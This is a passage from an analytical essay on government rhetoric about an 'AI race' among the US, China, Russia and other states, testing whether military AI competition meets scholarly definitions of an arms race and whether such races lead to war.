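The wording changed more from Biden to Trump than the thinking did. In the same farewell address, Biden warned that AI without safeguards could "spawn new threats", as Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a law article on how race talk affects regulation. In private, his senior officials told Axios that they had calculated every move to keep China from "beating us to the AI punch", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Trump's remark of September 2026, which Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, was public and did not mention safeguards.

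Hegseth uses the word "race" five times in his Department of War memorandum of January 2026. "Arms race" appears only once, in a paragraph about making software components easy to replace. In the unclassified text, he refers only to "adversaries" and "the enemy", without naming a rival country.

Hegseth's view of the race also differs from the White House's. The space race had a finish line on the Moon, but law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI has none, because rivals soon copy each advance. Hegseth also seems to see no finish line, since he expects military AI to be a race "for the foreseeable future", and he concludes that "speed wins". This makes his case for accepting more mistakes harder to defend, because the extra risk becomes permanent, whereas a government might reasonably take extra risks for a few years to reach a goal.

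The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), available online from AGORA, acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model produced a given answer, and proposes research to make AI more predictable for military use. It also calls for regular assessments of how widely security agencies in the United States and in competitor and adversary countries have adopted AI. Honest assessments could show that the United States is further ahead than its officials suggest.

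### China: against dominance, for catching up

Chinese diplomats present their country as an opponent of military competition in AI. In a 2021 position paper, they asked major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. At the UN Security Council in July 2023, Ambassador Zhang Jun urged states to "oppose the use of AI to seek military hegemony" and accused "a certain developed country" of obstructing other countries' technology. In July 2025, three days after Trump's plan came out, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

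Chinese leaders use more competitive language at home. The government's 2017 AI plan called for a first-mover advantage. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that China should occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. In April 2025 he urged the Politburo to master advanced chips and basic software.

Military texts are more explicit about rivals. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government wrote that the PLA "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries" and warned of a growing technology gap. In 2017, Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who ran the Central Military Commission's science and technology body, urged the armed forces to use disruptive technology to "overtake on the bend", a Chinese phrase for passing a rival when conditions change.

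If China thinks it is behind, it can sincerely object to another country's dominance while trying to catch up. A country that is behind gives up little by objecting, so the objection is weak evidence of how China would behave if it took the lead. The PLA and the Pentagon also share a reason to stress the danger of falling behind, since both want funding.

Researchers disagree about how far China's leaders share the American view. Abiri thinks they treat AI as a zero-sum contest for national survival. But a critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) says the stronger versions of the race story are "nearly exclusively promoted in the West". Transformer notes that China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for spreading AI through the economy, does not mention AGI, and that the state planning agency compares AI to electricity and the steam engine. The 15th Five-Year Plan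 mentions general AI only cautiously.

The critic has the better case on AGI. Xi Jinping's speeches are competitive, but they are mostly about chips and self-reliance, and none of them describes a point at which one country wins. However, the AI+ Initiative covers the civilian economy, so it is weak evidence of what the People's Liberation Army wants.

Commentators are sometimes blunter than officials. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told a conference in Malaysia in September 2026 that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance." Gao does not speak for the government, but ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) reported his remarks under a headline that attributed the warning to China. A reader who saw only the headline could mistake his opinion for state policy.

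### Russia: from ruling the world to sovereignty

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI will "become the ruler of the world". American authors have quoted the line ever since, but they less often mention that in the same talk he said he did not want anyone to have a monopoly and promised that Russia would share what it learned. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) uses the line to introduce a critique of the arms race narrative.

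Putin has since talked less about ruling the world and more about dependence on foreign technology. In 2019 he repeated his 2017 claim about ruling the world, but applied it to a country that secured a monopoly in AI. In November 2023 he called Western dominance of AI unacceptable and complained that foreign models ignored Russian culture. Two years later he described Russian-made generative models as a matter of sovereignty. This change fits Russia's position, since the country is short of chips and engineers and has little prospect of leading in AI.

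### Sovereignty, growth and self-reliance

*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) warns that an account limited to the United States and China may misrepresent how AI capabilities are spread around the world. Such an account also leaves out what other governments say they want.

**The European Union** talks mostly about sovereignty. Since December 2024, one of the European Commission's vice-presidents has had "tech sovereignty" in her job title. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, also used the word "race" at a summit in Paris in February 2025, arguing that Europe had not yet lost it. Her speech was mainly about industry and science.

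**Britain** stresses the economic return. The government called its September 2025 defence industrial strategy *Making Defence an Engine for Growth*, and ministers promise a "defence dividend" in jobs. In its 2022 AI strategy, the defence ministry aimed to be the world's most "effective, efficient, trusted and influential" defence organisation "for our size", which implies that it did not expect Britain to come first outright.

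**India** gave the most direct answer to Putin's 2017 remark. Defence Minister Rajnath Singh quoted it in July 2022 while presenting 75 new military AI products. He said that India had no wish to rule the world but needed enough AI that nobody could think of ruling India. The government uses the same language of self-reliance for tanks and aircraft.

**South Korea** combines self-reliance with exports. President Lee Jae-myung wants the country to be one of the world's top three in AI and top four in the arms industry. In a budget speech in November 2025, he warned that a country one day late in AI would fall a generation behind. He also describes AI as a race, but several countries can reach his goal of a high ranking without defeating one another.

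Domestic politics affects all these choices. British voters would not believe a minister who promised to beat China, but they might believe one who promised factory jobs.

### What race talk does at home

Calling the competition a race is useful to American officials and companies that want something from Congress. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told the publication Transformer.

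Transformer reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while companies such as Palantir and Scale AI, which prepares data for AI models, pressed for more. Alexandr Wang, then Scale's chief executive, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. In 2022 Scale won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million. But AI also improved greatly in those years, so the request would probably have grown even without the warnings. Talk of a race also does not always secure funding, since Congress has not passed the Pentagon's huge request for DAWG.

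Companies also use the China argument against regulation. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, though in his veto message he mainly objected that it targeted models by size instead of risk. In 2025 lobbyists used the same argument to support a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The House passed the ban, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

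Some of the claims were doubtful. Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

Race language has been used to support opposing policies. Biden's officials cited the race as a reason to keep advanced chips from China. Nvidia argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world, and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wanted Chinese AI to run on American chips. The publication Transformer has a stake in this debate and discloses that its main funder also financed CSET and RAND, two research organisations that supported the Biden approach.

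### Testing "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the policy that results from race talk the "Regulation Sacrifice". Governments put off safety rules to win first and deal with the risks later. If every country does this, all of them are exposed to the same dangers.

His evidence includes companies' March 2025 submissions to the White House, which was preparing the Action Plan. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and said state laws could undermine national security. Google wrote of a "global AI competition" and asked Congress to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic asked for fewer barriers to rapid deployment, but it also wanted the government to be able to test any powerful model quickly, a form of oversight.

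These documents show that companies used race language, but not that the companies persuaded the government to adopt it. Officials had asked for ideas "to sustain and enhance America's AI dominance", according to the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, so a company that wrote about dominance was partly answering the question. CSET found that the plan adopted many recommendations from the more than 10,000 responses, but those from four large companies are a small and unusual sample.

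Abiri argues that the Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if a lead lasts, safety rules slow developers down a lot, and being first adds more security than the rushed technology removes.

His evidence on leads is good. On a website where users compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. But a short lead can also be a reason to hurry. Suppose a developer is eight months ahead and a safety review takes two months. The review uses up a quarter of that lead, but would use up only about 3 per cent of a five-year lead. If work continues during reviews, the delay stays at two months for each later model.

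Abiri's figures show that commercial leads in AI models are short, but they do not show the same for military leads. A rival can copy a model in an afternoon, while the Pentagon needed years to build its work around Maven.

He is less convincing when he argues that rules impose little burden. Most of his examples come from other industries, such as a British scheme for testing financial products that cut approval times by 40 per cent. One survey he offers as early evidence on AI regulation is about investors in digital assets such as cryptocurrency. He also reports that a Chinese safety assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. This supports his point that China regulates AI too, but weakens his claim that the burden is small.

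The third part of his argument is the strongest. If a rival gets the same capability a few months later, the advantage of rushing soon disappears, but a flaw in a system already in service may remain. This applies directly to Hegseth's memorandum, but less to civilian safety laws, which often exempt the armed forces.

### The case for calling it a race

Defenders of the term start from the fact that the United States has a real rival in China. The PLA has asked for AI that finds submarines and tracks ships, capabilities it would need in a war with the United States. The Hill reported in July 2025 that outside observers generally agreed the White House was not exaggerating the race or its stakes. One observer it quoted was from Wedbush Securities, an investment firm, and such firms can profit from enthusiasm about AI. Even Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead is worth having.

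Some defenders believe much more is at stake. *Against racing to AGI* describes their view, which it rejects, as the belief that sufficiently powerful AI would give whoever controls it a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to take control of everyone else. On that assumption, coming second could be a permanent defeat. Dario Amodei made a milder version of this argument in 2023, when he told the Senate that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries with different values.

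Defenders also argue that large institutions need a reason to act. Within a year of the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in October 1957, the United States created DARPA (then called ARPA) and NASA and passed a major education law. Congress probably would not have acted that fast to improve efficiency. Hegseth faces similar inertia in the armed services and had to order them again to catalogue their data.

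But the same fear also led many American politicians to believe in the late 1950s that there was a "missile gap", with the Soviets far ahead in long-range missiles. The United States built up its own force quickly, but by late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful. Describing a competition as a race can make a slow institution act faster, but it isn't evidence that the institution is behind.

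There is little evidence so far that the language used to describe the competition has itself made the Pentagon adopt AI faster. The Pentagon had opened GenAI.mil before Hegseth's memorandum, and it then had to supply a war, which gave it another reason to move quickly.

### Can the word start the race?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race, and warned that the rhetoric could be harmful even if nobody was racing yet. A government that hears a rival promise to win may conclude that it has to compete, and may then cut corners on safety or see less point in negotiating. They wanted researchers and officials to describe AI development in ways that encourage cooperation.

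This is a security dilemma driven by speeches rather than weapons. In Richardson's model, if such talk made each state react slightly more strongly to the other, the build-up would be much larger wherever reactions were already strong. Rendall and colleagues apply the same reasoning to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They judge that China does not yet appear to be racing to build it, but that American policy could provoke China to start.

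There is a little direct evidence that race rhetoric makes it harder to argue for safety. Samm Sacks of New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the US Action Plan came out in July 2025. A Chinese participant told the group that the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh described this effect, but the evidence is one person's account, and people who want guardrails have their own reasons to blame Washington.

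The order of events also complicates the warning. China published its goal of leading the world in AI in July 2017, before American politicians talked much about an AI race, and according to Transformer, American fears of losing began with that plan. If the American rhetoric came later, it cannot have caused the plan, though it may have hardened Beijing's attitude since. The chip controls of October 2022 gave Chinese officials a stronger reason to distrust the United States than the title of any policy document, and the administration that imposed the controls preferred to talk about leadership rather than a race.

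## Whether the competition is an arms race

Scholars define an arms race more strictly than politicians do. They look for identifiable rivals, an unusually fast build-up on both sides, and signs that each side is responding to the other. The United States and China are clearly rivals, and some of each country's programmes are responses to the other's. There is much less evidence that both are building up military AI unusually fast, partly because nobody has comparable spending figures for the two countries.

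### The tests

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace defined an arms race as "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth" in the military spending of two or more states. The growth had to come from the rivalry rather than unrelated domestic causes, and the rivals had to be roughly comparable in strength. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent, sometimes as much as 20 to 25.

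A fixed threshold works badly for a country whose economy is growing at 10 per cent, as China's was for much of the 2000s. Nioutsikos, who studied Greece and Turkey, instead compares each state's growth with its own average over the rivalry and looks for periods when both states exceed their averages.

The United States and China pass the rivalry test easily, since each plans for a possible war with the other. Most other states with military AI programmes have no comparable rival. South Korea's technology is far ahead of North Korea's, for example, and Britain's main adversary, Russia, is short of advanced chips. Russia and Ukraine react to each other constantly, but two countries at war would arm as fast as they could anyway.

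### Is the build-up unusually fast?

Paul Scharre wrote in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that "there is no AI arms race." He relied mainly on Wallace's spending test. Bloomberg Government had counted about $5 billion of AI research and development in the Pentagon's fiscal 2020 budget, or 0.7 per cent of the total. Scharre also argued that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon, and that most private investment in it has nothing to do with weapons.

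The spending argument is incomplete because Wallace's test concerns growth in spending, while Scharre's figure is a share of spending. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's AI request more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, or about 31 per cent a year, which is faster than the growth Wallace described. But spending on almost any new technology grows quickly from a small base, and an army can pay for software by buying fewer tanks. Battleships before the First World War were also one category of weapon, but they took up a large part of the British and German military budgets.

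The fiscal 2027 request would have weakened Scharre's argument about scale. It included $54.6 billion for DAWG, although much of that was for drones and supplies. This was 3.6 per cent of the Pentagon's $1.5 trillion, five times the share he cited for all AI research. The congressional committees' bills would give DAWG between $1 billion and about $4 billion, well under half a per cent of the budget. On those figures, his argument still looks right for the United States.

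China's total military spending has grown fast, but it grew fastest before the current wave of AI. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, puts average growth at 12.7 per cent a year from 2001 to 2014 and 7 per cent from 2015 to 2025. CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* gives inflation-adjusted totals of $86 billion for 2006 and $335 billion for 2025, a nearly fourfold rise that averages a little over 7 per cent a year.

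Annual growth of 7 per cent is above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold for an arms race. It is also below China's average of 10.3 per cent since 2001, so the last decade would not count as an arms race under Nioutsikos's test either. But growth at this rate doubles spending every ten years, which a neighbour might reasonably find alarming even if it meets neither definition.

None of these totals shows how fast the PLA's spending on AI is growing. CSET's contract data cover only two years and may reflect changes in what the PLA publishes. The evidence needed for the most important test is therefore missing for China.

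Scharre still warned that armed forces might rush AI into service before testing it properly. He cited the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under pressure to meet its schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. That problem later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so armed forces can skip tests even without pressure from a close rival.

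### Comparing American and Chinese effort

Figures for military AI spending around 2020 can put either the United States or China ahead, depending on which are compared. *China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems and equipment. That is about a third of Bloomberg Government's $5 billion figure for the United States, but twice the Pentagon's AI request of roughly $800 million for 2021. These figures count different things, so neither comparison is sound.

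CSET's later total from public award notices is about $270 million a year, a sixth of its earlier estimate. The notices omit classified contracts and most major weapons, so the lower total does not mean the PLA cut its AI spending by that much. American figures can instead be too high, because people often quote what the Pentagon requested rather than what Congress approved.

Some of the largest AI spending totals are mostly civilian. Stanford researchers estimate that Chinese government funds invested about $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That averages $7.7 billion a year, nearly five times CSET's estimate for the PLA, but many of those companies make civilian products. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. Data centres for advertising and office software may eventually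 have military uses, but counting them as arms would classify nearly every large technology company as a weapons maker.

Counts of AI researchers depend on whom they include. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* reports that the American private sector has twice as many AI researchers as China's, while Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, cites estimates that the two countries have roughly equal numbers overall. Both may be right if more of China's researchers work at universities and state institutes. CEPA notes that there are so many statistics that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants".

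Market exchange rates also understate what China's military spending can buy, because Chinese soldiers, engineers and shipyard workers earn less than American ones. In *Estimating China's Defense Spending*, Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2024) adjusted for prices separately for different kinds of spending and estimated China's 2024 total at $471 billion, about 1.4 times the figure at market rates. They also counted comparable categories for both countries, which raised the American total to about $1.3 trillion.

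Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute reached a much higher estimate of Chinese military spending by adjusting for labour costs and purchasing power. The Bulwark's *China’s Getting Ready to Throw Its Weight Around* compares her estimate of $711 billion for 2022 with an American budget of $742 billion. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's (SIPRI) figures for 2025 are much lower for China and higher for the United States, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China overtakes US in spending on defense procurement*.

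| Estimate of all military spending | China | United States | China as a share of US |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIPRI, 2025 | $336 billion | $954 billion | 35% |
| Fravel and colleagues, 2024 | $471 billion | About $1,300 billion | 36% |
| Eaglen, 2022 | $711 billion | $742 billion | 96% |

Fravel and colleagues use a different method from SIPRI but get nearly the same ratio. The last row shows near-parity partly because it uses a narrower American total. Fravel and colleagues' comparison is the most useful of the three because it treats both countries alike, though outsiders still have to estimate China's spending outside its official budget.

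### The December 2026 estimate of equipment spending

*China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (CBS News, 4 December 2026) reported that the Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington defence consultancy, estimated the PLA's equipment spending in 2024 at $158 billion, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon's. By its estimate, China has led since 2022, when the gap was about $3 billion.

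The consultancy's founder, Jackie Deal, explained that it estimated what the United States would have to pay for comparable equipment instead of converting Chinese spending into dollars. If a Chinese yard builds a ship for $1 billion and an American yard would charge $2 billion for a similar one, the ship counts as $2 billion. This is a sensible way to measure how much hardware China is adding, but a poor way to measure how much of its wealth China is devoting to arms, because the estimate rises whenever American shipyards become more expensive.

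Analysts also have to decide which American system is comparable to a given Chinese one. The reported lead is only 4 per cent, so slightly overvaluing the Chinese equipment would be enough to create it. The CIA priced Soviet forces in a similar way in the 1970s. The economist Franklyn Holzman objected that the method overstated Soviet spending because it valued conscripts at American wages. Equipment estimates avoid the problem of soldiers' pay, but they still price one country's purchases at another country's costs.

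Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, has called threat inflation "a major problem" in assessments of China's military. He wrote that in June 2022, before the new figures, so it is a general caution. Deal replied that her method avoids the usual problems of currency conversion. It does, but the equipment may still not be comparable.

The estimate covers all equipment and has no separate figure for AI. It includes the large cost of a frigate but leaves out a DeepSeek model that a PLA laboratory downloads for free. The consultancy also found that American equipment spending slowed as China's accelerated. If so, the competition does not meet Wallace's definition of an arms race, which requires both countries to arm unusually fast at the same time.

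The estimate appeared while Congress was debating the Pentagon's $1.5 trillion request. Urging Congress to approve it, President Trump claimed that China spends "over 4 Trillion Dollars" on its military, including subsidies. That is more than eight times the estimate by Fravel and colleagues and more than five times Eaglen's.

### Who is reacting to whom?

Replicator, one of the clearest American reactions to China, was meant to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The United States was using autonomy to respond to those forces, not to Chinese AI. Scharre (2026) similarly describes the Pentagon's "third offset" strategy of 2014 as an attempt to use robotics and AI to make up for the larger forces of China and Russia. The United States would have had the same reasons for both efforts even if China had stopped all work on military AI.

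Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, showed in her 2017 study *Battlefield Singularity* that Chinese military thinkers paid close attention to the third offset. Many of the AI systems the PLA later requested are aimed at American submarines, ships and satellites. This is fairly good evidence that Chinese planners have American forces in mind. There is less evidence that a particular American AI programme caused a particular Chinese one. Kania also found that AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, impressed PLA strategists. Its developer, DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, was not working for any army.

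The PLA's drone work is just as hard to trace to one cause. China already had the world's largest civilian drone industry, and its officers could watch cheap drones destroy armoured vehicles in Ukraine. The PLA would have had good reason to buy drones even if the Pentagon had never announced Replicator.

One state's reaction to another is easiest to document in the chip industry. Chan told Congress that two rounds of American restrictions made self-sufficiency a priority for Chinese policymakers. The first, under the first Trump administration, covered Huawei and chipmaking machines, and the second, in 2022 and 2023, covered AI chips. Chinese-designed chips made up nearly 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, a market in which Nvidia had held 90 per cent or more before 2023. China's latest five-year plan also calls for "extraordinary measures" on technologies such as semiconductors.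 But China was already building its own chip industry before the restrictions, and it was reacting to losing a technology rather than to a rival's weapons.

Many programmes have other causes. According to Späth, more than 200 companies in Ukraine are involved in making AI-powered drones, because Russian jamming cuts the radio links of ordinary ones. South Korea is automating because its population of young men is shrinking, and British ministers promote defence technology as a source of jobs. Kempkey and colleagues note that 61 conflicts involving states were active in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. Every army can learn from these wars, and many may therefore buy the same drones at the same time without reacting to each other.

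Some American purchases have mixed causes. *Out of Ammo* (Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues, 2026) urges the Pentagon to buy cheap drones and sensors in large numbers within two years. The aim is to deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan, but the paper also argues that the war with Iran used up critical munitions that factories will need years to replace. If Congress pays for the drones, the budget will not show how much of the money was for each reason. Officials' stated reasons are only a partial guide, because mentioning China helps them get money from Congress.

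### Adoption, several races or dependence

Five years after denying that there was an AI arms race, Scharre warned in *Foreign Affairs* that the American military's technological advantage was disappearing. He now describes the United States and China as having "essentially technological parity" in AI, because Chinese models trail by only a few months. This is compatible with his earlier denial, since a country can lose its lead without an arms race, and Scharre is now mainly worried about how slowly the Pentagon adopts what American companies invent. But parity brings the two countries closer to meeting Wallace's requirement of comparable strength.

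Scharre's best evidence is historical. Britain pioneered aircraft carriers but had fallen behind the United States and Japan by the Second World War, partly because it put the air force in charge of naval aviation. He also cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who found that opponents in land wars between 1956 and 1992 were on average less than three years apart in military technology. If most opponents have similar weapons, how they use them should matter more.

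His comparison of drone production is weaker. Ukraine makes four million drones a year, while the US Army is acquiring 50,000, but most Ukrainian drones fly only a short distance to the front, and few could cross the Taiwan Strait. The same issue of the magazine carried an opposing essay by Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former director of national intelligence, which Foreign Affairs' *Who Will Win The Next War?* (2026) lists with the subtitle "Panic Is Misguided—and Counterproductive".

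Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that countries rose in past industrial revolutions by spreading general-purpose technologies through the whole economy, not by inventing them first or monopolising a leading industry. Germany led in much of the new chemistry, for instance, but the United States overtook Britain because it trained more ordinary engineers who could put machines to use. In a 2023 article, Ding and Allan Dafoe applied this argument to armed forces, with electricity as the main example. They expected AI's military effects to be broad but to take decades.

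On Ding's account, a few months' lead in frontier models matters little, and a country could lead on every benchmark and still fall behind. His cases concern economic power over decades, so they are a weaker guide to a war in the next few years. Software also spreads faster than electric motors did, as GenAI.mil's first year showed, but reorganising an army around a chatbot is much harder than trying one.

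Researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, doubt that the United States and China are competing for the same thing. Chan describes several Chinese races to make models more efficient, get people to adopt them and build AI into machines such as cars and robots, while American companies focus more on building AGI. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), he said that the idea of a single race "flattens everything". R. David Edelman, a former White House official, mostly agreed but thought that racing was more deeply built into China's politics than America's. Chan's account fits Chinese civilian policy well but is less useful for the PLA, which has to prepare for a particular opponent even if the rest of the government cares more about factories.

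By contrast, Späth argues in a paper the Austrian Institute for International Affairs produced with Austria's defence ministry that AI is a genuine race for the United States and China, in which coming second is a lasting loss. For other countries he recommends "managed dependency", which means choosing foreign suppliers carefully and bargaining over terms instead of trying to make everything themselves. This seems sound for a country like Austria, which can adapt an open model for logistics at a tiny fraction of the cost of training one.

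Späth's claim about the two leaders is harder to defend. He reports that open models catch up with the best closed ones within three to six months, and Chinese companies make many of the best open models. If that continues, the country in second place will be only months behind in models. Späth could reply that computing power and talent are harder to copy, and he warns that open models may stop catching up. But then the lasting race would be for chips and researchers, not for models or weapons.

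### Do arms races lead to war?

Wallace also tested whether arms races make wars more likely. He examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965 and sorted them by whether an arms race had come first.

| | Ended in war | Did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After an arms race | 23 | 5 |
| No arms race | 3 | 68 |

The difference between 82 per cent and 4 per cent depends heavily on how Wallace counted. He treated the world wars as many separate wars between pairs of states, although those pairs did not independently decide to fight. Paul Diehl corrected for this in 1983 and measured build-ups differently. He found that only a quarter of disputes after a mutual build-up led to war, and that most wars had no such build-up beforehand.

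Later studies mostly found some connection between arms races and war. In 2005 Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison identified arms races between rivals without first looking for disputes, and found that those rivals were more likely to fight. Susan Sample found that the link was much weaker after 1945, possibly because nuclear weapons made leaders more careful. Cause remains hard to establish because states that expect a war have good reason to arm for it, so a correlation would appear even if the arms made no difference.

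A formal model by the political scientist James Fearon helps explain why the record is mixed. Two similar states that can arm and attack may build up their forces until neither could gain enough from a sudden increase to make an attack worthwhile, and then stop. If reaching that level would cost too much, they fight at the start instead. Peace is more likely if technology favours defence. If the states differ enough in wealth or ambition, an arms race can end in peace or war.

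These findings carry over to software only in part. The historical studies measure arms by spending or troops, and none of them covers AI. Fearon's stable outcome also depends on a level of arms at which a state no longer gains from a sudden increase. Two states may struggle to find such a level, or to know that they have reached it, because an update can change thousands of drones overnight, whereas a battleship took years to build. But a state that falls a few months behind in software has less reason to start a war than one that faces years of inferiority at sea, unless its leaders believe that the next model will give their rival a permanent advantage.

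AI could also make war more likely without any rise in spending. Scharre compares armed forces that automate their decisions to traders whose programs buy and sell in milliseconds. Such programs have contributed to "flash crashes", in which prices collapse within minutes. Stock exchanges automatically halt trading when this happens, but no authority could halt two armies. The danger depends on how much each side lets its machines decide when to fire, and a government can change that without buying anything.
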